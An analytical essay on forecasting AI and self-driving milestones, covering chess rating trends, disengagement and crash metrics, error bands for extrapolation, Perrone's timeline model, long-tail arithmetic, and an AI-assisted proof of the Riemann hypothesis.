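Forecasters have often misjudged how much insight a task needs because they started from how hard it is for people. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find hard can be easy for computers, and vice versa. Armstrong and colleagues define it as high-level reasoning taking very little computation, while low-level sensing and movement take an enormous amount. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, two years after Navlab 5 crossed America with humans operating the accelerator and brakes.

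The usual explanation is that evolution has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people use these abilities without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improving machines in a single summer. They were leading experts, their plan broke the problem into sensible parts, and computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people had been able to do. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time. It was badly wrong, partly because the organisers had no reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence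 was harder than the mathematics.

Driving invites the same mistake. It looks like a modest skill because most adults learn it in a few months, but they start with at least fifteen years' practice at recognising objects and guessing what people are about to do. The lessons add road signs, rules of priority and the use of the controls, which are comparatively easy for a computer. By 2010 an automated Audi could climb Pikes Peak at the limits of its handling, which few human drivers could do, yet several years later a Google car could not handle some traffic cones.

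Motorways came first for the same reason. Andrew Chatham, who led Google's mapping, described motorway driving as "follow the curve and don't hit the guy in front of you". In a city, one pedestrian waits at the kerb for the signal, another ignores it, and a third is only waiting for a friend. People can usually tell these apart at a glance. Google's early software had trouble with all three, and the team later moved on to spotting pedestrians who might be standing behind a utility pole.

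The paradox is a good reason to distrust anyone who thinks driving must be easy to automate because teenagers can do it, but it is less useful for predicting when driving will be automated. If sensing mainly needed a great deal of computation, cheaper computers would eventually supply it, and that part of the problem would be engineering. But sensing for driving also needed a better method, and forecasters had to wait for someone to discover it.

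### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood family, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

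Forecasters expected the proof to come much later. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that the projected date on Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and still about 2035 a week before the announcement. He points out that some of those forecasts were stale, but the up-to-date ones were probably not close to 2026 either. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Williams, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

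Driving has had no equivalent of an error of nine years made one week before the event. Before Waymo opened its Phoenix service to everyone, it had spent years testing cars on public roads and months giving driverless rides to selected passengers. An established programme like this gives outsiders some warning, whereas an insight may give none, so Armstrong and colleagues' example has held up well.

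The proof needed both discovery and engineering. Tao had said in March that a solution would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he set out to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right place to try them on the real problem. Claude then went far ahead of him. His timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. But Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the AI's explanation of the proof is more than 250,000 pages long, so there was also a vast amount of detailed work.

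A human might have found a proof at about the same time. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it still has problems and is far from ready. If it is correct, forecasters would have got the date wrong even without AI mathematicians.

### Whether search can replace insight

These events could mean that people can now buy insight. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof, and that with enough of it and expert guidance, AI will eventually solve most of the important open problems. That would make mathematics a matter of sustained routine work. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used, so his proof is weak evidence for the claim.

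Better figures exist for an earlier search, which OpenAI began on 1 September 2026 by setting large numbers of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and a few other problems. A week later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of them, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. The agents found it in 88 hours. They used about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, on that problem and about 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the whole search would cost $15 million at a comparable model's public prices.

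A large, measured effort produced a solution to a problem that had been open for about 90 years. But the other 170 billion tokens did not produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI could announce. The company had also started its search after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the problems, which strongly suggested that the effort would be worthwhile.

How well we can forecast the result of a search depends on how well we know the chance that each attempt succeeds. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of success. If *p* is one in a million, that chance falls to 0.1%. A forecaster who knows *p* can use the budget to estimate when the problem will be solved, and the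 remaining work is to make enough attempts. For a famous open problem, nobody knows *p* even to within a factor of a thousand. *p* can also rise suddenly when a better model appears or somebody publishes a useful idea, as may have happened with the Riemann hypothesis in October.

Large-scale search can therefore make an insight achievable without making its date predictable. Armstrong and colleagues describe work as grind when people are confident that effort will succeed and can say roughly how long it will take. Automated search may increase that confidence long before anyone can estimate the time.

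Search also works best where checking an answer is quick and safe. A proof checker can reject a million bad proofs without harming anyone. Training a neural network to drive is a search too, since the computer tries one small adjustment after another and keeps those that reduce the error. In that sense, search turned Levy and Murnane's left turn into a problem of data and computing power years before it reached the Riemann hypothesis. But no program can certify a driving system the way Lean certifies a proof. A simulator can reject many bad versions, but only in situations it reproduces realistically, and the rest of the checking has to happen on roads with people on them.

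## Extrapolating a measured trend

When the remaining work is mostly engineering, a forecaster can plot some measure of performance against time, extend the line, and see when it reaches the level the milestone requires. This works only if progress on the measure is steady enough to extend and reaching a known level implies that the milestone has been achieved. MIRI stated both conditions in 2013 while looking for a way to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and knew of no measure that met them.

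Many measures either follow a steady trend or show when a milestone has been reached, but not both. Moore's law held for decades, but no number of components on a chip implies that a computer can drive, because somebody still has to write the software. A rate of serious crashes well below that of human drivers would come much closer to implying that a car can do without a driver, but for most of the field's history nobody had such a rate to plot.

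A measure that meets both conditions is worth looking for, because simple extrapolation has a good record. In Philip Tetlock's large collection of political predictions, pundits struggled to be more accurate than simple extrapolation.

### Computer chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they score better than expected and fall when they score worse. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the rule behind them. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should score, on average, this share of the points:

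expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each score half the points, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score just under 76%. A rating therefore has a clear meaning as a forecast of results. A program with the same rating as the world champion has an even chance in a match against the champion.

The ratings of the best chess machines also rose steadily. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, plots them from about 800, a beginner's rating, in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. He credits a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. That increase is about 23 doublings in 41 years, or one every 21 months, with a gain of about 80 points per doubling. Exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear growth in the ratings.

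Moravec's early figures are doubtful. AI Impacts used them in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) but could not find their source. The later record is better because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has tested programs against one another over thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the association's top rating stayed close to a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of ordinary progress, partly because the testers had moved some programs to faster computers.

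By 1991 the best chess programs had reached grandmaster level, which starts at a rating of about 2500. Their ratings had risen from 800 in 35 years, or about 49 points a year. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was the first player to pass 2800, about 300 points higher. At the same rate, programs would close that gap in about six years. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½.

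Such an exact result was partly luck. If the best program of 1991 had really been rated 2400, the same method would have predicted late 1999. Still, an error of two or three years would have been very good by the standards of AI forecasting. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the trend in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* and expected a computer to beat the champion by 1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*.

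The people who built chess programs did worse. In 1989 David Levy, a chess master who had followed the field for two decades, asked 43 participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human champion.

| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 13 |
| 1997 | 1 |
| 1998–2009 | 17 |
| 2010–2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

MIRI describes these answers as too pessimistic. The median answer fell between 1998 and 2009, so the typical participant may have been only a year or two late. The spread is more striking, because the participants worked on the same problem and could all see the same ratings, yet their dates ranged from 3 to 67 years away.

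Kasparov told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that he didn't think any computer would beat the world's best player before the end of the century. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) collected the views of five researchers, two of whom made forecasts about a match against the world champion. Anthony Marsland reasoned from expected advances in hardware that the champion would lose a 12-game match within 25 years, a safe but loose limit. Jonathan Schaeffer thought existing methods would fall short "for a long time to come". He pointed out that anyone could easily set up a position that a program did not understand at all, even if it ran a thousand times faster.

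Schaeffer may well have been right about those positions, but a program can misunderstand many positions and still win matches if they rarely come up or its opponents can't steer the game towards them. The rating already reflected this, because it measured how often the programs' weaknesses made them lose. Schaeffer's list didn't weight the weaknesses in this way. People who know a technology well are probably prone to this mistake, because they spend their days looking at what it gets wrong.

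Extrapolation can also support a sceptical forecast. In 1968 Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won. The straight line from a rating of 800 in 1956 puts the machines at about 1870 in 1978. Against Levy, who was rated 2380, they would be expected to score about 5% of the points.

Even in chess, a forecaster had to define the event carefully. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 did not show that it was the stronger player, because a player rated 100 points below an opponent still expects 36% of the points and will win some six-game matches. According to AI Impacts, the top machine rating did not pass the top human rating until 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, compared with Kasparov's peak of 2851. Beating the champion in a match and having a higher rating than any human were therefore nine years apart on the same trend.

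In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good extended the trend to a much larger milestone, writing that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of a machine more intelligent than they are. Chess ratings predicted chess results very well but had no known connection with general intelligence.

### From miles per failure to a date

For driving, the natural counterpart of a chess rating is the average distance a car travels between failures. If the distance is now *M* miles and doubles every *T* years, it will be *M* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* years. Setting that equal to the required distance and solving for *t* gives:

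time left = log₂(required miles per failure / current miles per failure) × doubling time

Suppose the cars have to become a hundred times more reliable. Since log₂ 100 is about 6.6, they need 6.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 16 months | 8.9 years |
| 24 months | 13.3 years |

The formula's result is not very sensitive to the level of safety required. Setting the requirement twice as high as necessary adds only one doubling time to the forecast, and setting it ten times too high adds 3.3. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. Such errors are also easy to make, as two estimates for Waymo's cars show.

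In 2018 Waymo's test cars in California averaged 11,017 miles between disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver took over or the system handed back control. Waymo (2019) announced this as a 50% reduction in the disengagement rate. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) gives the previous year's average as about 5,600 miles, so the distance doubled in about 12 months. At that rate, it would reach 1.1 million miles, a hundredfold improvement, in about 2025.

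Human Progress' *Waymo Drivers Are Way Safer 10x Than Humans* (2025) proposes a kind of Moore's law for the same company's safety and gets a very different answer. It estimates from insurance claims that Waymo's cars are 10.4 times as safe as human drivers, and says this factor has grown by 16.9% a year since 2009, doubling roughly every five years. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take 33 years.

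The 16.9% annual growth rate is calculated from one measured value, 10.4, and an assumption that the factor was exactly 1 fifteen years earlier, in 2009 (1.169¹⁵ ≈ 10.4). But nobody measured the safety of Google's first prototype without a supervisor, and it was surely much worse than a human driver. If it was a hundred times worse, the factor has doubled about every 18 months. The estimated doubling time therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed 2009 value.

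The disengagement figures are at least measurements, though two points are not much of a trend either. Even if the distance between disengagements had kept doubling every year, it would have been no more than about 45,000 miles when Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in October 2020. The figures did not show how much the cars had to improve before such a service could open. At that rate, a forecaster who thought they needed a hundredfold improvement would have predicted a date more than four years too late, and one who thought they needed only a doubling would have predicted a date a year too early.

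### Why disengagements were a poor measure

California requires companies that test automated vehicles there to report their disengagements each year, so for a while these counts were the best public data on the field. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) presented them as one sign of the company's progress. Journalists and investors used them to rank companies.

Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different events. A driver might take over to avoid a crash or because the car is being slow, and each company has to decide which of these disengagements to report. The count also depends on how cautious the drivers are. A company could lower it by telling them to wait longer before they intervene, even though this would make the tests more dangerous.

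Some of the samples were tiny. BMW came second in the 2016 table with one disengagement in 638 miles, according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. If disengagements happen at random, that result is compatible at the 95% level with a true average anywhere between about 115 and 25,000 miles per disengagement, so BMW's rank meant almost nothing.

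Companies also chose which roads to test on. A car on quiet suburban streets will go further between disengagements than the same car in central San Francisco. This makes comparisons between companies unreliable, and trends even less reliable, because companies move to harder roads as their cars improve.

Suppose a car goes 10,000 miles between disengagements in the suburbs and 1,000 miles in the city, and does 10% of its driving in the city. Its overall average is 1 / (0.9/10,000 + 0.1/1,000), or about 5,300 miles. A year later, both distances have doubled, and the company trusts the car enough to do half of its driving in the city. The overall average is now 1 / (0.5/20,000 + 0.5/2,000), or about 3,600 miles. The average has fallen by almost a third, even though the car goes twice as far between disengagements in both places. If the company had moved its tests to easier roads instead, the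 average could have risen without any improvement in the car.

Something similar seems to have happened more recently with Tesla's software. The distance between critical disengagements appeared to fall sharply from version 14.1 to version 14.2 in testers' figures. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, concludes that the software had not become worse. The early figure came from sparse data, and Tesla then released the software more widely, which brought in more varied driving conditions. When Roth compared the same testers before and after the change, they did slightly better with the newer version. He did find a real setback in version 14.3.2, in which the cars again braked for no reason, but it barely affected the rate of critical disengagements.

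Cruise is the best evidence that a good disengagement rate did not mean a car was ready. A few years after Waymo reported 11,017 miles per disengagement, Cruise led the California table with nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, or one every 96,000 miles. EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, a post by a chip designer with an interest in the subject, called the improvement impressive and noted that eight of the nine disengagements were meant to prevent an accident. But in October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian when a human driver would probably have stopped, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts.

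No one could have predicted the Cruise crash from the disengagement rate, which measured how often a safety driver stepped in during ordinary driving. The car failed in its response to a very unusual collision. The rate also left out remote assistance. Still, one crash doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were worse than its rivals', and part of the damage to Cruise came from not being fully truthful with regulators about what had happened.

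The counts had some value as a rough ranking. In early 2019 Robohub thought only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, with Zoox coming up behind, and all three later ran cars without drivers. A forecaster could reasonably have used the reports to decide which companies to watch, but not to predict when their cars would be ready.

### Crashes and insurance claims

Once a car has no safety driver, nobody on board can disengage it, so disengagements can no longer measure its performance. Researchers now use crashes and insurance claims instead. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* describes three sources of data. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25 million miles of driving and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers would have had. Waymo publishes running totals on a safety dashboard,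 which covered 96 million miles when the essay appeared. Companies also report crashes to the federal safety regulator, so outsiders can read the record of each one.

These are much better measures. A claim usually comes from someone outside the company, and it means roughly the same thing whether a person or a computer was driving. They also measure harm directly, so a low enough rate implies that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate.

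Crash figures still depend on what companies disclose. Tesla withheld its descriptions of 17 robotaxi crashes for months before releasing them in 2026, and Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs* reports that two of those crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. The kinds of roads the cars drive on also keep changing, as they did when disengagements were the measure. Comparisons with human drivers have to account for this, or a company that moves onto motorways will seem to have suddenly become safer or more dangerous.

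The main drawback of these data for forecasting is that they arrive late. Driverless cars must be on the road before anyone can count their crashes, so no one could have used the data to predict when the first driverless service would start. They are more useful for predicting later milestones, such as a service in fifty cities, but safety may no longer be the limiting factor for those.

### How quickly the error grows

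Even a good measure doesn't follow a straight line exactly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecaster should expect it to stray. They used the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and treated the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. An unusually good or bad year shifts the starting point for every later year, so the shocks accumulate. In the more common method of fitting a line through the data, each year's shock disappears by the next year, which makes long forecasts look more reliable than they are.

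A forecaster who estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead makes two kinds of error. The future shocks add up, and the estimate of the drift is itself slightly wrong, by an amount that matters more each year. If *K* is known, the expected squared error is:

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the drift. They are equal when *τ* equals *m*, that is, when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, the error from the drift is the larger of the two, and the forecast error grows almost in proportion to the distance ahead. Since *K* must also be estimated, the errors follow Student's *t* distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution.

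Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and the formula described the errors well once they accounted for good years tending to follow good years. They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On average, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

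The same method can give an error band for driving if failures per mile replace cost. Suppose a forecaster has ten yearly changes and a doubling time of 16 months. The rate of improvement is ln 2 / 1.33, or 0.52 a year, and Farmer and Lafond's average relation gives a *K* of about 0.42. For a forecast 8.9 years ahead, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 8.9 + 7.8 = 16.7. Its square root is 4.1, and multiplying that by *K* gives 1.7. With ten changes, an 80% band extends 1.38 times that amount on either side, or 2.35 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about 10.

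The forecast of a hundredfold improvement in 8.9 years therefore has an 80% band from about tenfold to about a thousandfold. The table shows how the band widens.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 80% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 times better | 0.9 to 3.1 times |
| 5 | 13 times better | 2.8 to 65 times |
| 10 | 180 times better | 14 to 2,400 times |

Most people want a range of dates instead. Under the same assumptions, there is a 10% chance that the cars will be a hundred times better within 5.6 years and a 90% chance that they will be within 16 years. The range extends further after the nine-year estimate than before it. "In about nine years" therefore means "probably between six and sixteen years from now", assuming that the measure is sound and the required level is known.

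The true uncertainty is probably larger. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had tended to rise. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the middle of a trend can't be sure which group the technology will end up in. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which widens the band. The study covered costs, so its average *K* is only a rough guide to how steadily a car's reliability improves.

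Counting the miles a self-driving fleet has driven, instead of the years that have passed, is unlikely to fix a poor forecast of the cars' reliability. Forecasting from miles resembles Wright's law, the economic rule that costs fall as cumulative production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time and found the production forecasts only slightly better. The two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

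### Perrone's model

A more elaborate approach models each obstacle separately and adds up the delays. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) does this for eight kinds of vehicle. Paul Perrone, who runs a company that develops automated vehicles, wanted something more objective than the gut feelings he had relied on for two decades.

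The inputs for robotaxis are as follows.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Moving objects the car must plan around | 55 |
| Computing power in a car in 2024 | 10¹³ operations a second, doubling every 2.5 years |
| Starting failure coefficient, *α* | 0.0001 |
| Rate at which testing reduces failures, *β* | 0.4 |
| Deaths in a fatal incident, *s* | 2 |
| Target rate, *λ* | 1 per 100 million miles |
| Test miles a year, real and simulated | 1 billion |
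| Production and approval | 5 years |

Perrone first estimates the computing requirement, assuming that planning around *n* objects takes 2ⁿ operations every tenth of a second, then reducing the total about a hundredfold for the shortcuts engineers use. The result is 340 times what a car's computer could do in 2024. Closing that gap would take 8.4 doublings, or 21 years.

Testing takes longer. In the model, the failure rate after *R* miles of testing is *α* × *s* × *R*^(−*β*), so the distance needed to reach the target is (*αs*/*λ*)^(1/*β*). For robotaxis this is 20,000^2.5, or 57 billion miles. Taxis face somewhat simpler conditions than private cars, so the model reduces this by 10%, which leaves 51 years of testing. Perrone assumes that 70% of the testing happens during the wait for faster computers, then adds the other 30%, nine months of final tests, and five years for production and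 approval, for a total of 57 years from 2024.

He therefore expects robotaxis to offer paid service with little or no remote help in 2051 and to be in broad use in 2081. For private cars, he expects the earlier stage in 2054 and broad use in 2067. For trucks on motorways, his dates are 2138 and 2253, which he describes as off the charts.

Waymo's present service does not refute these dates. Perrone knew that Waymo was already charging for driverless rides, but he considered the service closer to a pilot because of its remote staff and restricted areas. This is much the same argument as Brooks's, though Perrone made it in advance.

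The weakest assumption is *β*. Perrone did not estimate it from any company's failures. He chose 0.4 from an illustrative range of 0.3 to 0.5 and used it for every kind of vehicle. Because the formula raises 20,000 to the power 1/*β*, the choice decides almost everything:

| *β* | Test miles needed | Time to complete the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 million | 4 months |
| 0.4 | 57 billion | 51 years |
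| 0.3 | 220 trillion | 195,000 years |

With a *β* of 0.5, testing hardly matters, and the projected date for broad use moves from 2081 to 2051. Almost all of the remaining wait is for sufficiently powerful computers. That wait is also doubtful, because it depends on the computation needed for an exact search, which doubles with each extra object and which no practical car performs.

Because of the same sensitivity, Perrone's forecast has private self-driving cars coming into broad use 14 years before robotaxis, although he says that robotaxis need to handle only part of what private cars do. A private car that could drive itself anywhere in 2067 could surely also work as a taxi. The gap arises because he assumes two deaths per fatal incident for robotaxis and one for private cars, and the formula turns that factor of 2 into 5.7 times as many test miles for robotaxis.

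Perrone also assumes that testing stays at a billion miles a year for all 51 years. If the annual distance started there and doubled every year, the testing would take less than six years. Driving on real roads could not grow that fast for long, but much of the total is simulated, and simulation gets cheaper as computing does.

The model's structure is more useful than its dates. Unlike a single trend line, it separates work that can go on in parallel from work that has to wait. Perrone presents the model as a first attempt for others to improve with real data. The obvious improvement is to fit *β* to a company's record of failures and miles, then hindcast as Farmer and Lafond did. Until someone does that, the model can show which inputs matter most, but it can't support a date as exact as 2081.

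## Rare failures and the proof of safety

Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he told an interviewer that the work was still nowhere near done. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, a sceptical essay, quotes the interview at length.

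One perfect ride is weak evidence because it is short. A car that makes a serious mistake every 100 miles will complete about 90% of ten-mile rides without one. If it improves to one mistake every 1,000 miles, someone who rides ten miles each working day will typically see nothing wrong for months. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, by Waymo's estimate. Even if only one in ten of the improved car's mistakes hurt somebody, that would be one injury crash every 10,000 miles, about 26 times the human rate.

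### The long tail

Part of the difficulty is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose that after a fleet has driven *n* miles, the share of driving made up of situations it has never met is proportional to *n*^(−*b*), where *b* is a constant. To make that share ten times smaller, the fleet has to drive 10^(1/*b*) times as many miles, which is ten times as many if *b* is 1 and a hundred times as many if *b* is 0.5.

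The difference soon becomes enormous. In this example, 1% of driving is still new to the fleet after a million miles.

| Share of driving still new | Miles if *b* = 1 | Miles if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

Waymo's 3,000 cars drive about 200 million miles a year. At that rate they would cover a billion miles in five years and a trillion in about 5,000.

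The value of *b* depends on how quickly frequency falls from common situations to rare ones. Suppose the *k*th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1. After *n* miles, the fleet has probably met the situations that occur more than once every *n* miles, which are roughly the *n*^(1/*a*) most common. Adding up the frequencies of the rest gives *b* = 1 − 1/*a*. If frequency falls with the square of the rank, *b* is 0.5, and it gets close to 1 only if the tail is very thin.

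Nobody has published a value of *b* for driving. A company could use its own logs to estimate the share of new situations, with a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the statistician who extrapolated the chess trend. The company would divide the number of situations its cars have met exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 300 of 10,000 logged encounters were with situations met only once, about 3% of the next encounters should be with new situations. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers classify situations, since no two are identical in every detail.

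A self-driving car may handle a new situation by using what it has learned elsewhere, or by slowing down and asking for help. But a car that has met a situation once may still fail the next time. In 2021 Drago Anguelov, a vice president at Waymo, said that getting machine learning to handle cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem.

A large fleet also encounters rare situations far more often than any one driver. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers about 780,000 miles, and Waymo's cars cover five times that distance in a week. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, has said that what a person might experience once in a lifetime happens to the fleet every week or every month. This helps engineers find problems, but it also means that the fleet's safety can't depend on such situations being rare.

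*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns against concentrating on rare situations. It cites a finding that more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A company could therefore prevent every crash in unusual situations and still have most of its crashes. Unusual situations may still be more dangerous per mile. If they made up 1% of miles driven and were ten times as dangerous per mile as the rest, 91% of crashes would still happen in ordinary situations, because there is so much more ordinary driving.

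### The march of nines

Karpathy measures reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He calls progress in self-driving a "march of nines", in which each further nine takes the same amount of work, and thinks Tesla got through two or three of them in his five years there. By this measure, Navlab 5's 98.2% in 1995, which sounds nearly finished, was only about 1.7 nines.

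At Karpathy's rate, a nine takes between 1.7 and 2.5 years. Suppose a car completes 90% of its ten-mile trips without a serious mistake, which is about one mistake every 100 miles. To reduce that to one every 265,000 miles, the engineers need another 3.4 nines, or six to nine years. To reach one every 92 million miles, the average distance between deaths on American roads in 2013, they need six nines from the same starting point, or 10 to 15 years. A car that drives well on most days can therefore be a decade from driving alone. These figures are rough, because Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gained and didn't say exactly what he was counting.

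If mileage grows exponentially, his rule can be reconciled with the long-tail model, in which each nine requires ten or a hundred times as many miles as the one before. A fleet that doubles its total distance every year will multiply it by ten in 3.3 years and by a hundred in 6.6 years, however far it has already driven. Each nine then takes the same time, but only as long as the company keeps adding cars or simulated miles fast enough to sustain that growth.

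### How many miles would prove a car safe

The worst failures are so rare that it may be impossible to tell when a car is good enough to drive alone. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to prove their safety.

The simplest case is a perfect record. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Someone who wants to show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *p* has to drive until this chance falls to 1 − *C*:

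*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the cars have to drive three times the average distance between failures without having one. Kalra and Paddock used the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

The 95% means only that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The probability that the cars are safer also depends on how safe they seemed beforehand.

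Because *p* is in the denominator, it takes fewer miles to prove safety against more common failures. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the number of deaths, so proving safety against injuries takes about one seventieth of the distance.

| With 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
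| Miles to match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row drops the assumption of a perfect record. It gives the distance that cars 20% safer than human drivers would have to travel to have an 80% chance of proving it. The closer the cars' failure rate is to the human rate, the more failures it takes to tell them apart. If the cars were only 5% safer, the figure for deaths would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

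Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. Their arithmetic was right, but the companies didn't wait for statistical proof about deaths. By the end of October 2023, three years after opening its Phoenix service to everyone, Waymo had driven only about 7 million miles without a driver, less than 3% of the 275 million needed for that proof. A forecaster who assumed that the first service required it would have been far too pessimistic.

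Companies use other evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but fatal crashes caused by people are not a good sample of the ones that software might cause.

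Liu and colleagues propose a simulator test that doesn't depend on past crashes. They make dangerous events more frequent than in real traffic, then correct for this in the results. If simulated drivers cut in front of the car a thousand times as often as real ones do, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased crash rate from far fewer miles if the simulated drivers otherwise behave like real ones and the engineers know how often the events really occur. They would combine it with something like a driving test, in which the car has to handle a set of known situations.

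### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has now driven far enough for its injury record to be informative. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
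| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

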